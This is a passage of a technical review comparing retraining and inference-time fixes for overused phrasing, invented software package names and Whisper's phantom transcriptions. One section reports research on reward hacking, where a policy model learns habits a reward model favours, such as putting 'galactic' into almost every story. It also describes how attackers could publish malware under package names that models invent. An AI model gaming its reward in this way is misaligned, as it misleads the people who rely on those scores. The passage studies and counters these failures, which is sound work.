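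With the default margin of 2, suppose Nadia's logit is 3 below Elara's, Freya's is 1 above it and Isolde's is 2 above it. Nadia has a weight of 1 and a penalty of 5.0, Freya has a weight of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.3, and Isolde has a weight of 0. The weighted average penalty is 3.8, mostly from Nadia. Training doesn't push Isolde further ahead because its lead of 2 already makes it 7.4 times as likely as Elara.

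The other two terms keep the model close to its original state:

L_target = average of max(|y_j − y_j,ref| − τ, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens

L_other = average of (y_j − y_j,ref)² over all other tokens

where y_j,ref is a token's logit before training. The chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to τ, normally 0.5, without penalty, but any movement in another token's logit costs something. The full loss is

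L = L_pref + λ_target × L_target + λ_other × L_other.

The published settings are 0.05 for λ_target and 0.4 for λ_other, so the constraint is weaker on the tokens that need to move than on the rest.

Paech and colleagues measure drift in logits because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. In the lighthouse example, Elias, Thomas and Ruth had logits of 4, 2 and 1. Lowering Elias to 0 raises Thomas from 11% to 67% and Ruth from 4% to 24%, even though their logits haven't changed. A penalty on changes in probability, such as KL, would oppose those increases and change the logits of tokens that training should leave alone.

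DPO can learn from the same data, but it compares the rejected token with one alternative at a time. When both answers are a single token after the same text, its loss simplifies to

−log σ(β × (Δ − Δ_ref)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and Δ_ref is the gap before training. Only the gap between the two tokens appears in this formula, so nothing directly restrains the rest of the vocabulary. The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so training continues to push the two tokens apart after the alternative has won.

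Paech and colleagues tested these safeguards by changing them one at a time. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100.

| Version of FTPO | Writing quality | Listed phrases suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8 | 0% |
| Default settings | 67.9 | 84.5% |
| Margin effectively removed | 19.6 | 98.2% |
| No tether on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% |
| Stronger tether on those tokens | 69.7 | 55.9% |

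Without the margin, the model suppressed nearly every listed phrase but collapsed into repeating single words. Suppressing overused phrases takes large changes to the logits, and training that continues too long harms the output more than the phrases did.

### Four remedies compared

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 items. The sampler suppressed 100% of the listed phrases, and its writing scored slightly higher than the untreated model's. Token banning brought quality down to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. These are the results for the two training methods, with diversity of vocabulary set to 100 for the untreated model:

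| Method and list | Suppressed | Writing quality | Diversity | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
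| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

FTPO kept writing quality within about 1 point of the untreated model's. DPO lowered it by 4.8 to 13.2 points according to these scores, though the paper's text gives a range of 6 to 15. The difference was greater in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition builds up. There the untreated model scored 51.3, the FTPO models 47.5 to 52.3, and the DPO models 26.9 to 36.6.

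After FTPO training, general knowledge scores fell by 3.1 points with the shortest list but not at all with the longest. If the bans themselves were responsible, a longer list should do more harm, so the cause may lie in the individual training runs.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantages DPO, because the main experiment used a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 items, a β of 1.0 kept DPO's loss of quality below 1%, but suppression fell to 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data. FTPO still has an advantage, but a smaller one than the quality scores suggest.

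FTPO suppressed 89.5% of a 1,000-item list in Mistral Small but only 66.4% in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was prone to repetition after preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer.

The inference-time fix did better on suppression and quality, but training produces a faster model. The slow sampler is needed only to write about 2,000 texts for the training set, and the trained model then runs at its normal speed. The sampler makes more sense for someone who needs fifty stories, while a company that serves millions would make up the time spent on training almost immediately. FTPO learns from the sampler's corrections, so the experiment supports using a decoding rule to teach a model and then switching the rule off. It provides little evidence about data curation, since nobody removed "Elara" from the data that taught the model to use it.

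### What the scores can and cannot detect

The suppression scores count only listed phrases, so a sampler set to block all of them will score about 100% regardless of what it generates instead.

Other language models judged all the writing. Five of the six criteria in GPT-5's rubric concern defects: spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition. The sixth is overall quality. This rubric should reliably detect the collapse caused by token banning, but a one-point difference between FTPO and the untreated model means little. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which language models performed near chance when evaluating writing, and other research in which models failed to recognise overused phrasing. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the quality tests.

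The writing was all fiction. A second test with 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results, but those were creative prompts too. Models overuse different things in business writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) collected 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages from 18 models. For the typical model, "delve" and "tapestry" were no more common than in human writing, but em dashes were far more common. The lowest em dash rate for any model in any of the four kinds of writing was 12 times the highest human rate. Some of that gap may come from the age of the human texts, which include Enron's emails and old tweets, whose writers rarely typed em dashes. A list drawn from stories would miss these differences, and one drawn from last year's models may target words that current models no longer overuse.

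*SlopBench* also casts doubt on vocabulary diversity as a sign of good writing. All 18 models scored higher for diversity than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. FTPO's steady diversity scores are good evidence that training did not shrink the model's vocabulary, but they don't show that its prose became more like human writing.

### Whether new habits replace the old ones

When a model stops naming a princess "Elara", other names become more likely. FTPO is designed to spread the lost probability over several names, so that no single one replaces "Elara". Its software can also analyse the model's writing again and add newly overused phrases to the list, although the published settings for the 2,000-item list add none after the first round.

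Paech and colleagues offer indirect evidence that FTPO training did not simply replace old stock phrases with new ones. They compared the most overused words and phrases of many models and several human authors, and the FTPO-trained Gemma's list was closer to the human authors' lists than any other model's was.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues independently tested a larger FTPO-trained model, Gemma 3 27B. They had it write roughly 200 stories in four languages and measured the chance that two characters share a name. They also tried two remedies that leave the weights unchanged: a prompt that forbids the model's 20 most common names, and a method called speculative naming.

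| Model and remedy | Chance of a shared name | Most common names and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemma | 9.1% | Tiber (68), Elara (42), Elias (20) |
| FTPO-trained Gemma | 4.4% | Tiber (47), Elias (18), Flora (15) |
| Ordinary Gemma, names banned in prompt | 3.0% | Hemlock (44), Fitzwilliam (36), Zephyr (24) |
| FTPO-trained Gemma, names banned in prompt | 2.5% | Fitzwilliam (51), Bram (14), Wren (13) |
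| Ordinary Gemma, speculative naming | 0.4% | Alistair Finch (7), Renzo Bellini (5), Elowen (4) |

They conclude that FTPO suppresses the names on its list while new favourites grow. The counts only weakly support this. Training removed Elara from the top three, and the only newcomer, Flora, is much less common than Elara was. Tiber was already the favourite before training, so it is an old favourite that training failed to suppress. Fitzwilliam surges only when the prompt bans names, and it does so in the ordinary model too.

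Substitution is clearer when the prompt bans the names. Across 19 models, the ban cut the chance of sharing a banned name from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance of sharing some other name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, so new repetition offset about a fifth of the reduction. The replacements were also odder. In English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in the US civil register fell from 52% to 20%.

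Speculative naming did better because it keeps a record across stories, which an ordinary prompt or sampler doesn't. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names through Verbalized Sampling. Software checks how common each name was in the model's earlier output and in the current batch, then picks the most probable set in which every name is below 2%. If the model starts overusing a new name, that name's count rises and the software starts rejecting it. The placeholders and five proposals cut shared names by 89% on average without the record, and by 95% with it.

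An inference-time fix clearly outperformed the fine-tuned model on names. It doesn't require access to the model's weights or logits, but it uses 3.3 times as many tokens per story. Names are also an easy case because software can swap one for another without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas replacing a phrase like "heart hammered ribs" means rewriting the sentence around it.

Fine-tuning worked better on the stock phrases that open sentences. Their repetition fell only in the FTPO-trained Gemma, by about half in English. A general instruction to avoid clichés mostly had no effect on it or made it worse. The most common Spanish opening was just as frequent after FTPO, presumably because the training had targeted English phrases.

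### Later uses and later methods

FTPO has since proved useful against loops, where a repetition penalty can lower accuracy. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) applies it to the first token of the first repeat. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the share of answers that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Scores on other tests rose because the model completed answers it had previously failed to finish.

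Paech also wrote this report, so it is not an independent replication. It does contain direct evidence of substitution after training. After the first round suppressed the usual triggers, such as "Wait" and "So", other tokens could start loops elsewhere, and reducing those took a second round. Training for too long often created new loops. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, also used FTPO against loops and stopped training early. In every run, the penalties for drifting from the original model grew steadily until training stopped.

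Other researchers have tried to correct the reward that produces these habits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that reward models fail because they favour stock phrasing over expert writing. It derives grading criteria from expert human texts and reports large gains over standard training in writing academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add a penalty. Each answer then earns

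reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits it contains.

Without penalties, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With them, the final model scored 60.5 on a creative-writing test, compared with 54.8.

In a parallel experiment on counselling, the most common habits persisted at low rates and the list of penalties tended to grow. Baldo and colleagues looked for the same habits in the model trained without penalties and found over four per reply, compared with fewer than two in the model trained with them. Most of the habits added later therefore seem to come from the reward model itself rather than from the suppression of earlier ones.

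## Invented software packages: retraining compared with lookup and constrained decoding

Anyone can check whether a software package exists by looking up its name in a public registry, which is PyPI for most Python packages and npm for most JavaScript packages. The score therefore doesn't depend on a judge model's subjective rating, unlike the score for overused phrases, which readers can dispute. Many invented package names also recur across answers, so one experiment can test whether a remedy reduces both false statements and repetition.

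Invented package names are also a security risk. Anyone can publish a package, so an attacker could publish malware under a name that models often invent, and developers who trusted a model's advice would install it.

### How often models invent packages

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

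In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) collected package names by searching each answer for install commands, asking the model which packages its code needed, and asking which packages might help with the original question. The last question can produce names that the code never uses, so a hallucination rate of 5.2% doesn't mean that 5.2% of programs would fail. The most worrying invented names are the 43% that came back in all ten reruns of the same prompt.

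In April 2026, Churilov gave the same coding prompts to five newer models. The share of packages they named that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best of the 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 3.59%, so the best rate had not improved in about two years. At least the best open models had caught up, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 4.80%. The newer models' true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

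All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these are a single character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that models from different companies make the same mistake because tutorials often call a package by the name of a module inside it, and because models apply naming conventions where they don't hold. Either problem would be hard to correct by deleting data. The tutorials are accurate, and a model needs them to learn how to use the package.

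A careless check against the package registry PyPI can wrongly count Python's built-in modules, such as "math" and "json", as invented, because they come with the language and are not listed there. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of this mistake on eight small models. With ordinary sampling, it raised the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%. It also reversed the ranking of two other methods: self-refinement, in which the model reviews its own answer, went from 19.0% to 28.4%, while always choosing the most probable token went from 19.3% to 27.4%.

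Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points, but this may not apply to the 2024 figures. Churilov used the same method of extracting names, looked for built-in modules among the supposedly invented packages, and found none. The biggest error there was mistaking module names for package names, as with "import yaml", which loads the package PyYAML.

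### Retrieval, self-refinement and fine-tuning on the same models

Spracklen and colleagues also tried several remedies on two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote the results in *PackMonitor*. Retrieval, which put real package names in the prompt, lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24%. Self-refinement lowered CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 25.51%. SFT on examples free of invented packages lowered the rates much more, but it also made the models worse at writing code. The table gives the share of packages that did not exist and the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks.

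| | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, untreated | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Invented packages, after SFT | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Problems solved, untreated | 72.6% | 18.3% |
| Problems solved, after SFT | 45.7% | 4.3% |

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder failed more than a third of the problems it used to solve, a loss few developers would accept in a coding model. Spracklen and colleagues write in their abstract that the remedies maintained code quality, but their later summary reports a "notable decline" after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models often failed to follow instructions about answer format. The training seems to have taught the models one narrow task while making them worse at others.

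The poor result for self-refinement is more surprising. When Spracklen and colleagues asked models to check their own package names, some, notably ChatGPT and DeepSeek, identified the fakes with about 80% accuracy. CodeLlama may be worse at spotting fakes. But even a model that recognises and rejects a fake name can invent another in its place.

### Unlearning invented names

Perhaps SFT did so much damage because it changed too much at once. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method called Adaptive Unlearning, which makes the tokens of real package names more probable and those of invented names less probable. For all other tokens, such as the surrounding code, it trains the model on the model's own output, which keeps their probabilities close to the original.

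The loss adds up one term for each kind:

L = L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + L_other.

L_real and L_other are the ordinary next-token loss. The term for invented names is

L_invented = log(1 + r^β),

where r is the invented name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β sets how strongly training responds to the change. At the start r is 1 and the term is 0.69. If β is 1, the term falls to 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. Little remains to be gained after that, so training stops pushing. An older method, gradient ascent, rewards every further halving of the probability as much as the last, and can go on pushing until the model writes gibberish.

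When the researchers left the surrounding tokens out of the loss altogether in an early version, the model's coding deteriorated badly and some answers ran on without stopping.

Adaptive Unlearning also has to find the invented names, since nobody can list them in advance. It does so in a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20 coding requests.
2. Software compares the package names with a saved copy of PyPI and labels each token.
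3. The model trains on the labelled answers for several passes.
4. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues with the new version.

The rewording changes the phrasing but keeps the task and the libraries it needs, so the model can't succeed by memorising one prompt. With six rewordings per request, the rate on test prompts was 3.9%, compared with 10.7% with none and 6.3% with ten. Repeated passes also helped. The rate stayed at 13.8% when the model trained only once on each batch of answers before writing new ones.

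Spracklen and colleagues used two DeepSeek-Coder models to compare the method with gradient ascent and two other forms of unlearning. The other two are negative preference optimization, which uses only the suppression term, and partial model collapse, which trains a model on selected examples of its own output. The coding score is the average of four tests.

| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
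|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 21.23% | 67.0 | 27.75% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 67.0 | 13.75% | 77.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.17% | 66.1 | 17.58% | 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.7 | 16.66% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6 | 6.13% | 73.2 |

Adaptive Unlearning cut the rate of invented packages by 88% on the smaller model without hurting coding performance. On the larger model, it cut the rate by 78% but lowered the coding score by 4.2 points, whereas gradient ascent halved the rate and barely lowered the score. The larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The researchers suspect that this spreads the training signal too thinly, but they did not test this.

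The two package terms work better together than separately. On the 7B model, the hallucination rate was 12.06% when training only reinforced real package names and 12.42% when it only suppressed invented ones. Suppressing invented names doesn't teach the model which names to use instead.

These are impressive reductions, but the test was small and close to the training. ChatGPT wrote the 40 test prompts by rewording each of the 20 training requests twice. The results therefore show that the remedy works on reworded requests, but they are much weaker evidence that it works on new tasks. The untreated rates are so high because the researchers picked the 20 requests for provoking many invented packages. On the 7B model, Adaptive Unlearning used a learning rate five times that of the other methods, which may explain some of its lead.

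*LLM Ghostbusters* describes the change as surgical, which is accurate for code. The 7B model's next-token probabilities drifted by 0.08 on code, measured by KL divergence, and by 1.42 on questions about packages. But they drifted by 0.99 on ordinary instructions, nearly three times as much as under any other method in the table. The researchers did not test whether the model had become worse at following instructions.

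### Editing a small part of the model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, change far less of the model. Their method, BOUND, first looks for the weights that most favour invented names. For each request, it compares the logits of tokens that begin invented names with those of tokens that begin real ones, then traces the gap back to the blocks of weights that most affect it. It attaches small LoRA adapters to the top five blocks and trains only the adapters.

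The loss resembles that of Adaptive Unlearning. One term raises the probability of real package names, another lowers the probability of invented ones, and a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on related prompts close to the original. Training on 50 requests took under two minutes, and the add-on was 731 kilobytes, about 20,000 times smaller than a fully fine-tuned copy of the model.

Liu and colleagues tested the edit on three open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the average shares of packages that did not exist:

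| Task | Untreated | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, training requests | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Recommending packages, new requests | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

After the edit, the model recommended fake packages less often in response to new requests, a relative fall of 65.4%, but the fall was only 12.8% when it wrote code. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to correct the model itself. First-attempt HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 points, so the edit did little harm to the model's coding ability.

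After full fine-tuning on the same 50 requests, two of the three models had a 0% rate of invented packages when asked for install commands, but they had almost stopped naming packages. The share of answers with at least one real package fell from 66% to zero for Llama 3.1 and from 60% to 0.05% for Qwen3. Judged by hallucination rate alone, full fine-tuning would have looked like the best remedy in the study.

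The same study also tested an inference-time fix. The model suggested packages, software checked them against PyPI, and the model tried again with a list of names to avoid, for up to five rounds. On the training requests, this lowered the average rate from 44.6% to 29.4%, compared with 9.0% for BOUND. The comparison favours BOUND because it had been trained on those requests. Still, it shows that a registry check achieves little when it only makes the model guess again.

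### Looking names up before the model answers

Retrieval shows the model real packages from the registry before it answers. Djire and colleagues compared it with several decoding methods on eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recommended packages for 4,000 tasks, 1,000 in each of four programming languages. The table shows the average of the eight models' rates for each language.

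| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Most probable token | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| DoLa | 32.3% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Retrieval was the best method overall and cut the rate of invented packages by about two-thirds for Ruby and Rust. For JavaScript, however, it raised the rate by 12.7 percentage points and made seven of the eight models worse. Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that the index of npm packages or the search settings caused the increase, which would make it a fault in this retrieval system rather than in retrieval generally. Testing only Python would not have revealed the problem.

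DoLa, which compares a model's late and early layers, raised the average rate of invented packages, but nearly all of the increase came from the two DeepSeek models, whose rate rose from 31% to 83%. For the other six models, DoLa lowered the average from 29.3% to 23.1%, but simply choosing the most probable token did slightly better, at 21.7%. These results give little reason to use DoLa against invented packages for either group.

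A harder test put a nonexistent package in the request, as a user might after reading about it in another chatbot's answer. Mistral 7B had the lowest rates under ordinary sampling, but in this test its rates rose by an average of 47.8 points. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The decoding methods did poorly because they only reweight the model's existing probabilities, and a name in the prompt becomes very probable. Only retrieval brought in outside evidence, and most rates stayed above 40% even with retrieval.

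The study did not test retrieval on complete programs. Its models are also small, so the results are weak evidence about the large models that most developers use.

### Allowing only registered names

Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, which uses a package registry and constrained decoding to make it impossible for a model to write an unregistered name. It monitors the model's output and intervenes only after "pip install" inside a code block. From there until the end of the command, it removes every token that cannot lead to a registered name.

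Suppose a registry holds just three packages, called redfox, redwood and bluejay. The model has written "pip install" and has three candidates for the next token, with logits made up for this example.

| Next token | Logit | Chance before | Can lead to | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 4 | 67% | nothing registered | 0% |
| red | 3 | 24% | redfox, redwood | 73% |
| blue | 2 | 9% | bluejay | 27% |

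PackMonitor sets the logit of "green" to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and softmax divides the whole probability between the other two. If the draw gives "red", the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Logit | Chance before | Can lead to | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 4 | 66% | nothing registered | 0% |
| (space) | 3 | 24% | nothing, as "red" is not a package | 0% |
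| fox | 2 | 9% | redfox | 88% |
| wood | 0 | 1% | redwood | 12% |

Once the model has written "redfox", only tokens that end the name remain.

The example also shows a weakness of masking one token at a time. Without the mask, the model would have written "redfox" in about 2% of cases (24% × 9%) and, if "jay" follows "blue" 90% of the time, "bluejay" in about 8%. With the mask, redfox appears in 64% of cases and bluejay in 27%. Much of the probability of "red" came from the unregistered "redbird", but the mask does not correct for this when it allows "red". The result is always a registered name, but it may not be the one that was most probable without the mask.

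The list of real Python packages had 706,618 entries. PackMonitor converts it into a structure that shows which characters can come next at each point in a package name. Building this structure took 4.4 seconds and loading a saved copy took less than a tenth of a second, so an operator could refresh the list every day.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 rounds of coding requests generated by another model. Without a fix, 3.25% to 8.39% of the packages the models named did not exist. With PackMonitor, the rate was zero for every model. PackMonitor only lets a model name packages on a list, and the test counted a package as invented if it was not on that same list, so the result follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software works. None of the other inference-time fixes reached zero, and retrieval slightly raised the rate for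 Qwen2.5-Coder.

With the mask, the models still named packages but invented none. DeepSeek-Coder named 1,648 packages with the mask and 1,847 without it, while CodeLlama named about 50% more with it. The paper reports a delay of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response, which matches its results for four of the models, but CodeLlama took 0.58 seconds longer with the mask.

The mask left HumanEval scores unchanged, while fine-tuning had lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score by 26.9 points and CodeLlama's by 14.0. However, the mask would rarely have switched on in this test, because HumanEval tasks are short functions that need no install command.

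PackMonitor's guarantee is also narrow. It covers install commands in a chat, but not import statements, files that list a project's dependencies, or the build settings that a coding agent might write. PackMonitor also needs access to the logits.

### Why the rates do not line up

It is tempting to rank the remedies by their final rates, with PackMonitor at 0%, Adaptive Unlearning at 2.56% and BOUND at 15.3%. The untreated rates show why this would be a mistake. Four of the studies tested the same model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, on Python and without any remedy:

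| Study | What the researchers counted | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PackMonitor) | Packages in answers to newly generated requests | 8.39% |
| Djire and colleagues | Packages recommended for a task | 12.6% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Packages in install commands and in answers to follow-up questions | 16.14% |
| Liu and colleagues (BOUND) | Packages recommended for requests known to provoke inventions | 44.1% |

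Every row uses the same model, yet the rate varies fivefold. BOUND's figure is so high because its researchers kept only requests for which more than half of the model's answers contained an invented package. They also counted a package as invented if it was first released after the model's training data ended. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that earlier work found the rates and patterns also depend on the model, its size and the programming language.

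Comparisons within one study are safer, and their results are mixed. In the 2024 work, SFT beat retrieval and self-refinement but reduced coding ability so much that it was impractical. Newer training methods avoid most of that loss. Where PackMonitor can be used, it does better than any of them because it leaves no invented names in install commands and doesn't change the weights.

*LLM Ghostbusters* makes the best case for training anyway. A filter has to run on every answer and doesn't change the model's tendency to invent names, whereas a retrained model keeps its improvement wherever people run it. This is a fair point about models that people download and use without a checker. It would be stronger if someone had shown that the improvement extends to all the places where package names appear. The Adaptive Unlearning tests counted the names a model gave when asked which packages it needed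 or would find useful, not those in the code itself. The BOUND tests did check the code and found only a small improvement.

None of these experiments removed text from pre-training data. They tested retraining a finished model, sometimes on carefully filtered examples, and the value of cleaning up pre-training text about packages remains unknown.

### Packages that exist but are wrong or malicious

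A recommended package can exist and still be unsuitable for the task. Djire and colleagues compared the packages that models recommended with the ten real packages whose descriptions best matched each task. On average, only about 15% of the recommendations were among those ten. The measure is rough, because a useful package may have an unusual description, but it suggests that many recommendations would be poor even if every name existed. Constrained decoding may add to these cases by turning an invented name into a real but irrelevant one, which would install without the error that an invented name causes.

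Malware is the greater danger, and every remedy that relies on a registry can miss it. Once someone has registered an invented name, a lookup finds it and a decoding mask allows it. Adaptive Unlearning would even train the model to recommend it, which is why Spracklen and colleagues say that the copy of the registry used for training needs an audit first.

Churilov found that only 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, had become registered packages within about six months, and at least one carried malware. Some were probably harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

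A company can reduce this risk by replacing the public registry with a list of packages its staff have vetted. PackMonitor accepts any list, so the company could add or remove a package in seconds. A retrained model would still name packages that are on PyPI but not on the company's list, unless the company trained it again.

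## Phantom sentences in speech recognition

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes transcribes silence or background noise as "Thank you for watching." A software package's existence can be checked against a registry, but no list can show whether this sentence is a hallucination, because it is correct if someone said it. Researchers have tried to prevent the error by filtering the model's input and output and by fine-tuning the model. They can easily score the results on recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty.

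### How silence becomes text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. An encoder turns the sound into a numerical representation, and a decoder predicts the transcript one token at a time from that representation and the text so far. Radford, Kim and colleagues, who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". When the audio contains little speech, the decoder's predictions depend mostly on which text is common in transcripts.

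Whisper was trained to output a special no-speech token for segments without speech. But Radford and colleagues found that the probability of this token was not reliable enough on its own. They combined a no-speech threshold of 0.6 with a check on how probable the transcript is, so a stock sentence that the decoder predicts confidently can still appear in the transcript when nobody is speaking.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) supports the view that the decoder causes much of the hallucination. With 30% of the audio masked, a small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words that nobody said, 86% of them in repetitive loops. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser without a language model, mostly inserted phonetic garble, and loops made up less than 2% of its insertions.

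The stock sentences probably come from captioned web video, but this is an inference. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed internet audio, and Radford and colleagues found that many transcripts were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. A caption file may show a sign-off or a credit while only music is playing, which would teach the model to connect the two. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) cites outputs such as "subtitles by the amara org community" as signs of training on video transcripts. OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot trace the phrases to their source, as with "vegetative electron microscopy".

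Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, also suspect that Whisper was trained on YouTube videos. They cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but this doesn't show that Whisper itself was trained on them.

The cause of another Whisper fault is better documented. Early versions guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names that the model could rarely infer from 30 seconds of audio. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker labels.

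### Invented text in real speech

Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper in 2023 on 13,140 short segments from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and with a control group. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group, and longer pauses made invented text more likely.

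About 38% of the invented passages were harmful, for example because they described violence, made up relationships or health conditions, or imitated a broadcaster. When one speaker retelling *Cinderella* stopped mid-sentence, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

These figures probably understate how often stock sentences appear. Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented text by running each segment through Whisper twice and comparing the transcripts, so they would have missed an invented sentence that appeared in both.

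By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Services from five other companies produced none on the same segments. That comparison favours the other services because the researchers chose segments on which Whisper had failed.

Ordinary transcription errors are also more common for speakers with aphasia. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six services using transcripts from October 2023. In every service, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia.

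### A few phrases account for most phantom text

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of clips from YouTube. The rest included city noise, everyday sounds, and computer-generated noise and silence. The researchers left out music and anything tagged as containing voices.

Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Ten phrases accounted for about half.

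The particular sound in a recording had little influence on which phantom phrase Whisper produced. When the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings to set lengths, Whisper produced phantom text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips. Fewer than a third of these outputs matched the text it had produced for the original recording.

Because the phrases recur, software can search for them. Barański and colleagues built a list, the "Bag of Hallucinations", from outputs that appeared more than four times and that a separate language model rated as unusual in English. They removed these phrases and looping text from transcripts. They also tried speech detectors, which cut out the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper transcribes it.

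They compared these remedies by adding new background sounds before and after short spoken recordings. The table gives the results for sounds that did not overlap the speech.

| Remedy | Files with a listed phrase or loop | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
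| Loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, loop removal and phrase list | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The untreated word error rate exceeds 100% because Whisper added more words than people had spoken. The middle column contains zeros because the researchers counted only loops and listed phrases, then deleted both. Word error rate is a better guide, and by that measure a good speech detector did better than the phrase list, and using both was best.

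### Finding and retraining the responsible heads

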